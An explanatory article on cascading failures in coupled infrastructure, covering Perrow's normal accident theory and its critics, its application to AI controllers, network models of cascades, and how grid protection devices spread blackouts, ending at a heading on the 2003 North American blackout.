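# Cascading Failures in Tightly Coupled Automated Infrastructure

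## Normal accident theory and what makes failures spread

In a cascading failure, one part of a system breaks down and makes other parts break down in turn. The best-known examples are large blackouts, but telephone networks, cloud computing services, shared software and supply chains can fail in the same way. Automatic controllers already run much of this infrastructure, and some operators now give part of the work to AI systems.

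Much of the vocabulary for discussing such failures comes from the American sociologist Charles Perrow. In *Normal Accidents* (1984, revised 1999), he argued that certain systems will eventually have serious accidents however carefully people run them. Engineers and other sociologists have disputed almost every part of that claim, and several authors have recently applied it to AI.

### Basic terms

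Ian Dobson, an engineer at Iowa State University who studies blackouts, compares a cascade to a day of crowded appointments. The first appointment starts late, so the next one probably will too, and by the afternoon the person is missing appointments. A free half-hour at noon might have stopped the delays from building up. This is an example of slack, which is spare capacity, stock or time that can absorb a disturbance.

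A common-cause failure can look like a cascade from outside, but the parts fail together because they share a defect or an input, not because one brings down the next. Two alarm clocks on the same socket both stop in a power cut, though neither affects the other. The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024 began this way, when a single faulty update crashed Windows computers around the world. The difference matters for preventing a repeat. Running one clock on a battery would keep a power cut from stopping both, whereas moving them to separate rooms on the same circuit would not.

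Two systems are interdependent when each needs the other to work. For example, a filling station needs electricity for its pumps, and the electricity company needs fuel from the station for its repair vans.

A containment boundary is a division built into a system to keep a failure within one part. A household fuse box provides several, so a faulty kettle may cut off the kitchen sockets but leave the lights on. The North American grid is divided in a similar way. Physics Today's *What's wrong with the electric grid* describes three networks (Eastern, Western and Texan), each of which keeps all its generators in step on alternating current. Only direct-current links join the networks, so the coupling between them is much looser than the coupling within them.

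### Perrow's argument

Normal accident theory starts from the premise that nothing people design, build and run is perfect. *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow's encyclopaedia entry on the theory, lists design, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies and environment as the places where faults can arise. Designers know this, so they add backups, buffers and alarms, which work against the failures that somebody foresaw. Occasionally, though, two or more failures, each perhaps trivial, combine in a way that nobody anticipated, and the combination gets past the safeguards and baffles the operators.

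Perrow calls a system interactively complex when its parts can affect each other in ways its designers and operators did not foresee. Such systems typically have parts that sit close together, equipment that serves two functions at once, feedback loops, and instruments that give only indirect information. An assembly line, which Perrow calls "linear", has few of these features. If a machine in the middle breaks, it will not interact unexpectedly with a fault near the end. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm another has many more of them.

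Tight coupling is a separate property, in which the link between two parts has little spare time, little buffer and few alternatives, so trouble in one quickly reaches the other. In a tightly coupled process, the steps must follow a fixed order, nobody can pause them, and the only substitutes are the ones the designers provided.

Interactive complexity and tight coupling are each tolerable alone. A university is interactively complex, but if a lecturer falls ill there is time to find another. A dam is tightly coupled, and its failure may be unstoppable, but everyone can understand what has happened. When a system has both properties, its operators face situations they have never seen and do not have time to work them out. Perrow concludes that such a system will at some point have an accident that nobody could have prevented. He calls this a system accident or a normal accident. It is "normal"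 because the possibility is inherent in the system, though he expects such accidents to be rare.

Perrow argued that better management could not easily solve the problem, because tight coupling and interactive complexity call for opposite kinds of organisation. Fast, invariable processes need central control by someone with a view of the whole system, while unexpected interactions need people on the spot who can see small failures and have the authority to act on them. He found no clear solution short of redesigning the system and accepting that it would be less efficient.

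Adding safety equipment does not eliminate the risk of accidents, because every device is one more part that can fail, send a misleading signal or interact with its neighbours. It can also make people bolder. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) severely criticise Perrow in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, but they accept this point and illustrate it with the Challenger space shuttle, which broke up in 1986. The shuttle's booster joints had a backup rubber seal, called an O-ring. Managers approved a launch in cold weather partly because they trusted the backup, and the failure of the primary seal then led to the failure of the second.

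Perrow set complexity against coupling in a chart of familiar systems. Some of its entries were:

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | dams, power grids, rail transport | nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft |
| Loose coupling | assembly lines, most manufacturing, trade schools | universities, research firms |

Perrow classed power grids as tightly coupled, like nuclear plants, but as linear rather than complex. Brown (2018) explains in *Keeping the Lights On* that the coupling is tight because producers must generate electricity at the moment customers use it, since storing it is rarely cost-effective. If grids are linear, a blackout should usually be what Perrow calls a component failure accident, quick and perhaps unstoppable but not hard to understand. It is debatable whether his classification still suits a modern grid with many automatic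 controllers, such as the one that collapsed across Spain and Portugal in April 2025.

Perrow also narrowed the theory's scope after the year 2000 passed without disaster. Many computers failed because of the date change, but the failures stayed isolated, partly because of extensive repairs beforehand. He still concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than he and others had thought, and that the theory suits single, hard-wired systems, which may be only loosely linked to each other. Anyone who uses it to predict a cascade across several infrastructures therefore has to show that they are tightly linked.

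### Three Mile Island

The March 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania prompted Perrow's work. In this type of reactor, pumps circulate water through the hot core and on to steam generators, which carry the heat away. A tank called the pressurizer keeps the water under enough pressure to stay liquid.

In *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), Perrow traces the accident's probable start to a faulty valve that let water into the plant's purification equipment. Staff had noticed the fault before but had not fixed it. Two other valves, shut for a routine test, were still closed. Then a relief valve on the pressurizer stuck open and cooling water began to escape. The operators did not know this because the control room indicator showed only whether a signal had gone to the valve, and it read "closed". They could have checked the drain pipe, but the valve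 had been leaking for weeks, so the readings there were no longer reliable.

An emergency system started to inject water at high pressure, and the operators cut it back to about half. The official inquiry treated this as a blunder, although no gauge showed the operators the water level in the core. They saw pressure falling in the core and rising in the pressurizer, a combination that even an official of Babcock and Wilcox, the reactor's manufacturer, called mysterious. They cut back the injection because they had learned to avoid filling the pressurizer completely, which can damage the plant. This also left the core short of water, and more than half of it melted. Perrow believes the whole core might have melted if a newcomer to the control room had not seen the problem about two hours in.

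The plant's design gave operators little time to think. Its steam generators could boil dry in two or three minutes, compared with fifteen or thirty in other firms' designs. So many alarms were sounding that the operators had to turn some off, and at one point the computer's printed log was running an hour and a half behind.

Perrow counts four failures. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The staff could easily have handled any one of them by itself.

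Perrow himself describes in detail an earlier incident that makes it harder to call the accident at Three Mile Island unforeseeable. In September 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had cut back the injection in the same way. An engineer at Babcock and Wilcox wrote a memo urging the company to warn its customers, but the memo moved slowly between departments, and the warning went out only after Three Mile Island. Perrow replies that utilities were sending the regulator some 2,000 reports of safety events a year, and only hindsight shows which of them mattered. He adds that the corrected instructions turned out to be dangerous when operators followed them at another plant some months later, and the instructions went back to something close to the old version. The second point is stronger because it suggests that experts still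 did not understand the system well enough to write a safe rule. But it does not excuse the use of an indicator that could not show whether a crucial valve was open.

### Objections and replies

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Karl Weick and their colleagues studied organisations that ran hazardous operations for long periods with very few accidents, including US aircraft carriers, air traffic control and electricity grid management. They called these high-reliability organisations. The people in them are preoccupied with failure, distrust simple explanations and, in a crisis, let those with the most relevant experience decide. On a carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor can call off a landing. The researchers argue that if such habits can keep a dangerous system safe for decades, serious accidents are avoidable.

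Scott Sagan, a political scientist, tested both theories on accidents and near misses in the US nuclear weapons system. Perrow reports that Sagan found the high-reliability theory inadequate because training was often ineffective, groups protected their own interests, and the organisation either failed to learn from accidents or drew the wrong lessons. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024), a study of software in military accidents, describes a near miss from 1979. Data from a training tape entered the missile warning computers at the same time as a brief circuit failure in a ground station, and the United States began preparing to retaliate against a nonexistent Soviet attack.

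Near misses are ambiguous evidence, however. Leveson and colleagues observe that because no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident, Sagan's cases could show either that people were lucky or that the defences held. Their more damaging criticism is that the high-reliability researchers picked organisations with good records and credited the habits they found there, without showing that the same habits would work elsewhere. Several of these organisations also had plenty of slack. Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors and keeps aircraft well apart, so controllers have time to correct mistakes. A sailor who calls off a landing on an aircraft carrier can only move the aircraft to a safer state, at least in the uncrowded skies around the ship. On this reading, the safe organisations are safe partly because their designers loosened the coupling, which is close to what Perrow recommends.

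Another criticism is that the theory's scope is unclear. Hopkins, in *The limits of normal accident theory*, argues that Perrow's concepts are ill-defined and apply to a very small category of accidents, and that the theory appears to be wrong in some crucial respects. Perrow's own writing supports the charge of vagueness. In 1981 he wrote of parts that are highly interactive or "tightly coupled" as if the two were the same thing. In a footnote to the 1999 edition, which Leveson and colleagues reproduce, he admitted that he may have inferred the complexity and coupling of some industries from a rough idea of how often they had accidents, which would make the chart circular. His best reply is a study by Frederick Wolf and Eli Berniker, which defined the two properties well enough to measure them in petrochemical plants and, by Perrow's account, supported the theory. However, the study is a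 limited test because it covers only one industry, while the theory is applied to systems ranging from dams to universities.

Perrow concedes that there have been few system accidents. He does not count Bhopal, Chernobyl, Challenger or the Exxon Valdez oil spill among them, because he says designers, managers and workers made large, avoidable mistakes in each case.

Leveson and colleagues compare Perrow's chart with accident records and find a poor match. Commercial aircraft are in the dangerous cell but are remarkably safe, while manufacturing is in the safest cell even though many plants are dangerous. The manufacturing example is flawed because the dangerous plants they cite are refineries and chemical plants, and Perrow lists chemical plants as complex and tightly coupled. The aircraft example does count against his chart. Leveson and colleagues think he went wrong by classifying whole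 industries, since two nuclear plants of different design may differ greatly in both complexity and coupling. They would have engineers assess each design separately.

Leveson and colleagues also accuse both camps of confusing reliability with safety. A part is reliable if it does what its specification requires, whereas a system is safe if it does not cause unacceptable losses. The Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft lost in 1999, shows that a system can be unsafe even when its parts are reliable. Its legs produced a spurious signal when they unfolded during descent, as engineers would expect. The software treated the signal as a landing, as its specification required, and shut down the engines. The craft crashed although no part had failed, so backups would not have helped. Perrow's definition of an accident as a kind of failure fits this case badly, though his idea of unforeseen interaction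 fits it very well. Leveson and colleagues prefer to remove the hazard, simplify the design or decouple its parts, which they say often reduces complexity. Perrow's claim that safety measures make things worse is therefore strongest when applied to redundancy and weak when applied to engineers' other methods.

Ding objects that some accidents in complex, tightly coupled systems are not "normal", because people already understood the cause and had a remedy. In the 1991 Gulf War, for example, an American Patriot missile battery failed to intercept a missile that killed 28 soldiers at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia. The battery's software lost precision when it ran for a long time without a restart. Specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but had not treated it as urgent because they did not expect anyone to run the computer for so long. Ding finds a similar history behind the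 three accidents he examines in detail, including the Patriot's attacks on friendly aircraft in 2003. He blames a development process in which users see the software only when it is too late to change it.

Ding concedes that one of the 2003 incidents partly fits Perrow's theory. Several Patriot radars following the same aircraft produced false missile tracks, an interaction that would have been hard to discover in advance. The larger problem with using Ding's cases against Perrow is that they resemble Three Mile Island, where specialists also knew about the faulty valve. A defect can be familiar to an engineer in one office and incomprehensible to a distant operator with one minute to decide, so the two explanations may both be true. Ding's has the advantage of identifying something a software buyer can change.

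### Applying the theory to AI

A learned controller gets its behaviour from training on data rather than from rules an engineer wrote. Two of Perrow's signs of complexity, indirect information and limited understanding, apply to it. Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, use machine translation as an example. Older translation programs worked in separate steps, and developers could check the result of each. A modern neural network does the whole job at once, so developers have no intermediate results to check, although merging the steps also removes some parts that could have interacted. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) makes the broader point that giving AI components a larger role makes a system harder to understand and normal accidents more frequent.

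Systems become more tightly coupled mainly by getting faster. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) argues that automation takes away time, visibility and the chance for a person to step in. One of its examples of software risk, however, is a common-cause failure. In 2007, eight F-22 fighters lost navigation and other systems as they crossed the international date line because they all ran the same faulty software. Slowing the aircraft's computers down would not have prevented this. A fleet of identical learned controllers could fail in the same way even if no controller could affect another.

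Matthijs Maas made an early case for "normal AI accidents" in 2018. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) summarises his reasons as the complexity and opacity of AI systems, the speed at which they interact, the competing objectives of their designers and the race between developers. The last two are pressures on organisations. In Perrow's scheme, such pressures make small failures more common and so more likely to combine, but do not by themselves make a system complex or tightly coupled.

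Bianchi and colleagues make the strongest claim, that under current methods a normal accident involving AI is only a matter of time. They classed the AI of 2022 as complex but loosely coupled, because few products fed one model's output into another, and expected future AI to be complex and tightly coupled, like nuclear plants. Developers now routinely connect language models to other software and to each other, so the 2022 classification is out of date and the prediction about coupling looks sound. The evidence for the accidents themselves is weaker. Bianchi and colleagues classified AI by judgement, without measuring anything. Most of their cases, which include a mistranslated greeting that led to an arrest and children who ordered toys through a voice assistant, look like component failures or missing safeguards. They also say that Chernobyl unfolded as Perrow had outlined, which he denied.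 *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) correctly reports that he attributed such disasters to serious managerial failures.

A confirmation screen might lower the risk. Bianchi and colleagues suggest one for cars controlled through a language model, so that the car would ask before carrying out an operation. This adds slack only if the person has the time and information to give a considered answer. In one of the 2003 Patriot incidents, the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire and little basis for overruling the machine's classification. Automation can also loosen coupling directly. Proximity warning devices help keep aircraft apart, and good alarms on a ship's bridge give the crew more time to react. The USS John S. McCain, a destroyer that hit a tanker in 2017, had alarms, but Ding reports that the crew ignored them because the display was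 too crowded to interpret.

Changing the number of controllers is a less certain remedy. According to *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, decentralising a system reduces its coupling but increases its complexity, while centralising it does the reverse. On that view, splitting one large AI controller into many small ones would reduce one of Perrow's problems, tight coupling, but worsen the other, complexity.

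Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, uses the rival theory to argue that in high-risk uses the AI and the people around it must together function as a high-reliability organisation. That is a sensible aim, but the criticism by Leveson and colleagues applies here with some force. The organisations that La Porte studied had nearly complete technical knowledge of their equipment, and the equipment changed slowly. Operators of a learned controller have neither advantage if they cannot explain its outputs and its developer replaces it every few months. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) follows Leveson more closely. It combines Perrow's idea that failure is an ordinary behaviour of a system with a procedure from systems engineering, in which engineers identify the states that precede a loss, then redesign the system so that it cannot enter them or add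 controls that return it to normal. They can do this for an AI system without settling whether accidents are inevitable, although they will miss any dangerous state that nobody has thought of.

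## Mathematical models and simulations of cascades in connected networks

Perrow's theory describes the kind of system in which failures may combine, but it gives no way to calculate how far a failure will spread. Researchers calculate this by representing the system as a network of nodes (such as substations or computers) joined by links (such as power lines or cables), then choosing a rule for how failure passes from node to node. A node's degree is its number of links.

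### Branching processes

The simplest model ignores the network's layout and only counts failures. It sorts them into generations, starting with the initial failures, then the failures they cause, and so on. Each failure causes a random number of failures in the next generation, with an average of λ (lambda).

Let λ be the average number of further failures that each failure causes. If λ is 0.5, then 100 initial failures lead on average to 50 more, then 25, then 12.5. The expected total is 100 × (1 + λ + λ² + ...). When λ is below 1, the series adds up to 1/(1 − λ), so the total here is 200. It would be 1,000 if λ were 0.9 and 10,000 if λ were 0.99, so a small rise in λ matters much more when λ is already close to 1. If λ is above 1, a cascade may continue until there are no parts left to fail.

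*Exploring cascading outages and weather via processing historic data* (2017) reports a λ of 0.28 for historical outages of power lines. 100 initial outages would grow to about 139 by the formula. The effect is concentrated in the larger events. Cascading roughly doubled the probability that more than one line would go out, and it made an event with more than five outages about ten times as likely.

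A branching process cannot identify which line will fail next, so it is little help to an engineer deciding which line to strengthen. It also usually assumes that the average number of further failures caused by each failure, λ, stays constant, whereas in a real grid the surviving lines may become more heavily loaded as the cascade continues.

### Thresholds

*A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (Watts, 2002) takes the network's layout into account. Watts was mainly interested in how people copy each other's decisions, but he argues that infrastructure failures belong to the same class of problems. In his model, a node fails once at least a fraction φ of its neighbours have failed.

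Suppose φ is 0.18 for every node. If a node has five neighbours and one of them fails, the failed fraction is 0.20 and the node fails too. With six neighbours the fraction is only about 0.17, and the node survives. Watts calls a node vulnerable if the failure of one neighbour is enough to bring it down. A single failure can grow into a very large cascade only if the vulnerable nodes form a connected cluster that extends through the whole network. In a large random network, this happens when

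Σ k(k − 1) ρ(k) p(k) > z

where p(k) is the fraction of nodes with degree k, ρ(k) is the fraction of those nodes that are vulnerable, and z is the average degree. Dividing the left side by z gives the growth factor of a branching process that runs through the vulnerable nodes, so the condition is the familiar one that λ must exceed 1.

Large cascades can occur only within a certain range of connectivity. With too few links, the network is fragmented and a failure cannot spread far, while with too many, most nodes have so many neighbours that one failure among them is not enough to make the node fail. *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014) gives a simple version of the upper limit: when all nodes share the same threshold φ, large cascades can occur only if φ is less than 1 divided by the average degree.

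Near the lower end of the range, cascades come in all sizes, and larger ones are steadily rarer. Near the upper end, almost every cascade dies out at once, but on rare occasions one spreads to nearly the whole network. This happened once in a set of 1,000 simulated shocks with about six neighbours per node, and nothing about that shock would have distinguished it in advance from the other 999. A long record of harmless faults would therefore be poor evidence that such a network is safe. Watts could not tell which real systems behave like this because he lacked data on the sizes of their cascades.

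The threshold rule fits some equipment badly. It makes well-connected nodes resistant to failure, since each neighbour counts for less. But a pump that needs both electricity and cooling water will stop if it loses either, however many other connections it has.

### Load redistribution

In many networks, a failed node harms the others by leaving them with its work. In 2002 Motter and Lai, in *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks*, proposed a model of this process. Every pair of nodes exchanges one unit of traffic along the shortest path between them, and a node's load is the number of these paths that pass through it. Each node can carry somewhat more than its normal load:

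capacity = (1 + α) × initial load

The parameter α measures spare capacity. When a node fails, its traffic shifts to the new shortest paths, and any node whose load now exceeds its capacity also fails. This process repeats until no node is overloaded.

In a ring of seven nodes, A to G, a node's load can be defined as the number of shortest paths that pass through it, including those that start or end there. Each node is an end of six paths and lies in the middle of three more, so its load is 9. If A fails, the other nodes form a chain, B–C–D–E–F–G, and traffic that used to go through A has to cross the middle of the chain. D is then an end of five paths and lies in the middle of six (from B or C to E, F or G), so its load rises to 11. By symmetry, E's load also rises to 11.

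| Nodes | Load before | Load after A fails | Capacity if α = 0.20 | Capacity if α = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B and G | 9 | 5 | 10.8 | 11.25 |
| C and F | 9 | 9 | 10.8 | 11.25 |
| D and E | 9 | 11 | 10.8 | 11.25 |

If α is 0.25, the cascade stops there and the six remaining nodes stay connected. If α is 0.20, D and E both fail, leaving two isolated pairs. The threshold is α = 2/9, or about 0.22. D and E are the nodes farthest from A, so a model in which failure passes only between neighbours would not have predicted their failure.

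Motter and Lai simulated networks of about 5,000 nodes. In networks where a few nodes had very many links, removing the most heavily loaded node shut down or cut off more than 60% of the others when each node could carry 20% more than its normal load. Even when each node could carry twice its normal load, more than 20% were lost. Random failures did little harm because most nodes carried little traffic. Networks in which every node had exactly three links did not suffer cascades, even when each node could carry only 5% more than its normal load.

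The two researchers also applied the model to a map of the western US power grid. Removing one heavily loaded node reduced the largest connected part to less than half its original size, even when α was 1. This result is less alarming than it seems because the model assumes that electricity takes the shortest path, when it actually divides among all the available paths according to their electrical properties.

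In *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010) simulated failures in 40 areas of the eastern US grid and compared several measures of the damage. One was connectivity loss, the average share of generators that a node could no longer reach, which they calculated from the network map alone. Another was the size of the blackout in a simulation of power flow. Averaged over many runs, the two measures showed similar trends. For individual failures, however, the correlation was only 0.477, and many failures with a connectivity loss below 10% caused very large blackouts.

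A planner who relied on the map alone might protect the wrong equipment. An earlier network model by Wang and Rong suggested that attacks on nodes carrying little power could cause disproportionately large failures, and such work attracted attention from governments and the press. In the power-flow simulation, however, removing the ten busiest nodes in an area blacked out 72% of demand on average, compared with 20% for ten random nodes and 5% for the ten least busy. These results do not fully refute Wang and Rong, who measured load differently, and the blackouts that Hines and his co-authors used as their standard were also simulated. Their comparison is still good evidence against relying on maps alone, because the power-flow model at least includes the physical laws that govern current flow.

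### Interdependent networks

The models so far describe a single network. Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, model two, such as a power grid and the communication network that controls it. Each node depends on one partner in the other network, and fails if that partner fails or if it loses its connection to the main cluster of its own network. Damage to the grid therefore disables some communication nodes, which may cut others off from the main communication cluster. The grid nodes that depend on them then fail, and the cascade continues until no more nodes fail.

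Suppose the links within each network are random, with an average degree of k. Let p be the fraction of nodes that survive the initial damage and P the fraction still working at the end. In a large random network, the probability that a node has at least one link to the working cluster is 1 − e^(−kP). For one network by itself, this gives

P = p(1 − e^(−kP))

With two interdependent networks, the node needs a link to the cluster in its own network and its partner needs one in the other, so the factor appears twice:

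P = p(1 − e^(−kP))²

The collapse is abrupt because the term in brackets is squared. When P is small, that term is close to kP. For one network, the right side is then about pkP, so a small working cluster can survive as long as pk is greater than 1, and P shrinks smoothly to zero as p falls to 1/k. For two networks, it is about pk²P², which is much less than P when P is small, so a small working cluster cannot sustain itself. When p has fallen to about 2.455/k, P is still about 1.256/k, but any further damage reduces P to zero.

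For example, if the average degree is 4, a single network keeps a main cluster until random damage has removed about 75% of its nodes. The interdependent pair collapses once the initial damage reaches about 39%, and just before that point 31% of the nodes are still working. The review *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020) treats this change from continuous decline to sudden collapse as the main sign of the added vulnerability.

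A single network withstands random failures better if a few of its nodes have very many links, because these hubs hold it together. The interdependent model reverses this result, because a hub may depend on a partner with only one or two links, which is easily cut off. For the same average degree, paired networks are therefore more vulnerable when their degrees vary more.

### When connections reduce risk

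Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht (2011), in *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks*, found a benefit to joining networks, although Buldyrev's model might suggest keeping them apart. Their model uses a different rule for failure. Units of load land on random nodes, and when a node's load reaches its degree, it topples and passes one unit to each neighbour, which may then topple too. A unit arriving at a node with k links topples it with probability 1/k, and a toppled node passes on k units. Each unit passed on therefore leads on average to one more, so λ is exactly 1 and cascades of every size occur.

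"Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks" (Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht, 2012) simulates two networks of 2,000 nodes each and varies the proportion of nodes with a link to the other network. Raising this proportion from almost nothing to about 7.5% reduced the chance of a cascade covering more than half of one network by about 70%, because the neighbouring network absorbed excess load. Beyond that level, the chance rose again, as the links also carried in load from the neighbour.

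Adding links between the networks benefits each one, but it also makes the largest cascades across the pair bigger, because every new link adds capacity and the system as a whole holds more load. When the simulation replaced internal links with links between the networks, instead of adding new ones, the largest cascades did not grow significantly. The two owners may also prefer different numbers of links. In a simulated pair with unequal capacity, the smaller network did best with about 5% of nodes linked and the larger with about 30%.

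The model omits the physics of electricity, so the 7.5% is not a design target for a real grid. *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence* (Korkali, Veneman and colleagues, 2017) includes power flow. It also includes the reason for connecting the networks, which both earlier models leave out. A communication network lets a control centre see overloaded lines and reduce supply or demand before the lines fail.

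They started from a model of the Polish grid with 2,383 nodes, linked some or all of them to communication nodes, and disabled 5% of the nodes at random. They tried three assumptions about how failures cross between the networks:

| Version | What happens when power or communications fail | Effect of more links |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | Communication nodes keep working without grid power | Risk falls |
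| Intermediate | A communication node is more likely to fail the more load its grid node has lost | Risk falls |
| Vulnerable | As in the intermediate version, but a failed communication node also shuts down its grid node | Risk rises |

When Korkali and his co-authors ran Buldyrev's model on the same grid, more links always increased the risk. They consider the vulnerable version unrealistic, because grid operators' control networks almost universally have backup batteries, and a substation does not switch off just because it loses contact with the control centre. They point to the Italian blackout of September 2003, when communication failures reportedly hindered the restoration of power, which would have prolonged the blackout rather than spread it further.

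The case for the intermediate version is good with respect to batteries, but the simulated control centre is very capable. Every minute it collects accurate measurements and calculates the best response, and its software never sends a harmful command. If faulty or hijacked software could send such commands, more links would let it disrupt more equipment. The simulation therefore supports connecting a grid to a good controller, as long as failures have few ways to spread between them. It does not show whether a controller that can itself cause failures would lower the risk.

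Korkali found that either full connection or none was always best, whereas Brummitt found an optimum in between. But Brummitt's links carry load between two grids, and Korkali's carry information and commands, so there is no reason to expect the same optimum for both.

### How planners simulate real systems

A planner working on a real city or country has to begin by finding out which systems depend on which. The usual classification comes from Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly (2001), in *Identifying, understanding, and analyzing critical infrastructure interdependencies*. It has four types:

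- Physical: one system needs a material output of another, as a water pump needs electricity.
- Cyber: one system needs information from another, as a railway needs its signalling data.
- Geographic: the systems are close enough for one local event to damage them all.
- Logical: the link works some other way, for instance through prices, laws or people's decisions.

Geographic links often lead to common-cause failure, as when a digger cuts a power cable and an optical fibre in the same trench. Logical links get less attention. According to the Center for Infrastructure Protection & Homeland Security (2016), most analyses concentrate on physical and cyber links and, to a lesser extent, geographic ones.

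The classification is one of six dimensions in the scheme. *Identifying and Analyzing Dependencies in and among Complex Cyber Physical Systems* lists the others as the type of failure, the characteristics of the infrastructure, its state of operation, its environment, and its coupling and response behaviour. Planners need these because a link's importance can change over time. For example, a hospital's dependence on the grid is more serious while its generator is out for repair.

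The input-output inoperability model quantifies the dependencies between sectors. Yacov Haimes and colleagues adapted it from the economist Wassily Leontief's tables of trade between industries. A sector's inoperability, q, runs from 0 (working normally) to 1 (not working at all). It equals the direct damage to the sector plus the losses passed on by the sectors it depends on.

Suppose that a complete loss of electricity would remove 50% of telecommunications, and a complete loss of telecommunications would remove 20% of the electricity supply. A storm directly removes 18% of the electricity supply and does no direct damage to telecommunications. Then

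q(electricity) = 0.18 + 0.2 × q(telecoms)

q(telecoms) = 0.5 × q(electricity)

Substituting the second equation into the first gives q(electricity) = 0.20 and q(telecoms) = 0.10. The loss of electricity exceeds the initial 18% because that loss removes 9% of telecommunications, which removes a further 1.8% of electricity, and so on. Each round of this loop removes a tenth as much electricity as the last, so the total electricity loss is 18%/(1 − 0.1), the same formula as for a branching process.

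This method is quick and can cover a whole economy, but it assumes that doubling the direct damage doubles the final loss, so it cannot reproduce the sudden collapses in Watts's or Buldyrev's models. Modellers also often estimate its coefficients from what industries buy from each other, which can understate how much one industry depends on another. A telephone company, for example, may spend little on electricity and still be unable to work without it.

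Agent-based models replace the averages with individual decision-makers, or agents, each a piece of software that follows its own rules. A simulated hospital might start its generator when the mains fail, order diesel after six hours, and cancel operations if no delivery comes. The modeller runs the simulation many times with random variations and records how often serious shortages follow. This approach can represent stocks, delays and changes of behaviour, which the inoperability model loses by averaging. But it needs far more information, and the modeller has to guess where nobody knows how people would react. Different sets of guesses may reproduce the same past event but give different forecasts for the next one.

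Planners can also link detailed simulators that specialists have already built for each sector. A power simulator works out which pumping stations have electricity and passes the result to a water simulator. The water simulator calculates the pressure in the pipes and sends back whether the power stations still have cooling water. Both then move forward by one time step. *Analysis on Cascading Failures of Directed–Undirected Interdependent Networks with Different Coupling Patterns* describes how Wang and colleagues linked power and water simulators using the High Level Architecture, a standard that lets separate simulators exchange data and keep to the same clock. Linking simulators preserves the physics of each sector, but if they exchange results only once an hour, they will miss any feedback that takes minutes.

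### Testing the models against records

Modellers can't cause large blackouts as experiments, so they test their models against records of past failures. The simplest model has produced the best results. Ren and Dobson (2008), in *Using Transmission Line Outage Data to Estimate Cascading Failure Propagation*, used nine years of records from a system of about 200 lines to estimate how many lines failed initially and how strongly the failures propagated. They then used these two estimates to predict the distribution of the total number of outages. Dobson and Carreras (2010), in *Number and propagation of line outages in cascading events*, did the same with utility data and found that the prediction closely matched the observed distribution.

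The match is evidence that a branching process can describe how many lines fail. It is weaker evidence that the process can forecast that number, because both quantities used to predict the totals came from the same records as the totals. It also doesn't test predictions of where failures occur, which is the purpose of the detailed simulators. Dobson, Newman and Reynolds-Barredo (2016), in *Obtaining Statistics of Cascading Line Outages Spreading in an Electric Transmission Network*, made a stricter test possible by placing recorded outages on a map of the grid and measuring how they typically spread. A simulator should be able to reproduce those patterns as well as the totals. Dobson et al. also argue that an approximate model is better than leaving cascades out of calculations for which a detailed model is impractical.

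Detailed grid simulators are more trustworthy for the start of a cascade than for its later stages. Korkali and his co-authors describe methods for calculating the effect of a single outage as relatively mature, but not those for long sequences of failures. Once several lines are out of service, the flow of power, the automatic controls and the operators' decisions affect one another, and no single model captures every mechanism. These assessments date from 2008 to 2017, so they are weaker evidence about grids that have since added many more automatic controls.

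Models that span several sectors are harder to test. Utilities routinely log line outages, but failures that cross between sectors are rarer, and each organisation tends to record only its own part. A planner can check the power simulator against power records and the water simulator against water records, but an error in the assumed link between the two systems could pass both checks.

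## How blackouts spread through power grids

In most large blackouts, automatic devices disconnect lines, generators and customers one after another, usually to protect equipment from damage. The models described above reduce these devices to a simple rule, such as a limit on load. In a real grid, the devices respond to several physical quantities, and how a blackout spreads depends on which one is out of range.

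### What a grid keeps in balance

Alternating current should complete 50 cycles per second in Europe and 60 in North America. This frequency stays steady only while generation matches demand. When demand exceeds generation, the missing energy comes from the generators' rotation, so they slow down and the frequency falls across the whole connected grid. If it falls too far, generators disconnect, which makes the shortage worse. To prevent this, automatic load shedding cuts off blocks of customers as the frequency drops.

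Voltage varies more from place to place. It depends largely on reactive power, which is energy that moves back and forth between a grid's equipment and its electric and magnetic fields without doing useful work. A surplus raises the voltage and a shortage lowers it. Power stations can supply or absorb reactive power. Among simpler devices, capacitors supply it and large coils called shunt reactors absorb it. A transmission line absorbs reactive power when heavily loaded and produces it when lightly loaded, so high voltage is most common on lightly loaded networks. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) gives the example of a sunny day, when local solar panels meet much of the demand and the long-distance lines carry less.

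Each line can also carry only a limited amount of current. Current heats the metal and makes it expand, so an overloaded line may sag into a tree. If the line then goes out of service, its current moves to other lines, much as traffic moves to other nodes in Motter and Lai's model.

Protective relays act on all three quantities. Each relay takes measurements at one point and opens a circuit breaker if they cross a set limit. After a short circuit, or fault, this usually isolates the damaged line within a tenth of a second, and everything else keeps running. But a relay that protects a generator from high voltage will disconnect it even if the rest of the grid badly needs its power. The grid can therefore collapse even when every relay works as its owner intended. Leveson and colleagues describe this as the difference between reliability and safety.

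### The North American blackout of August 2003

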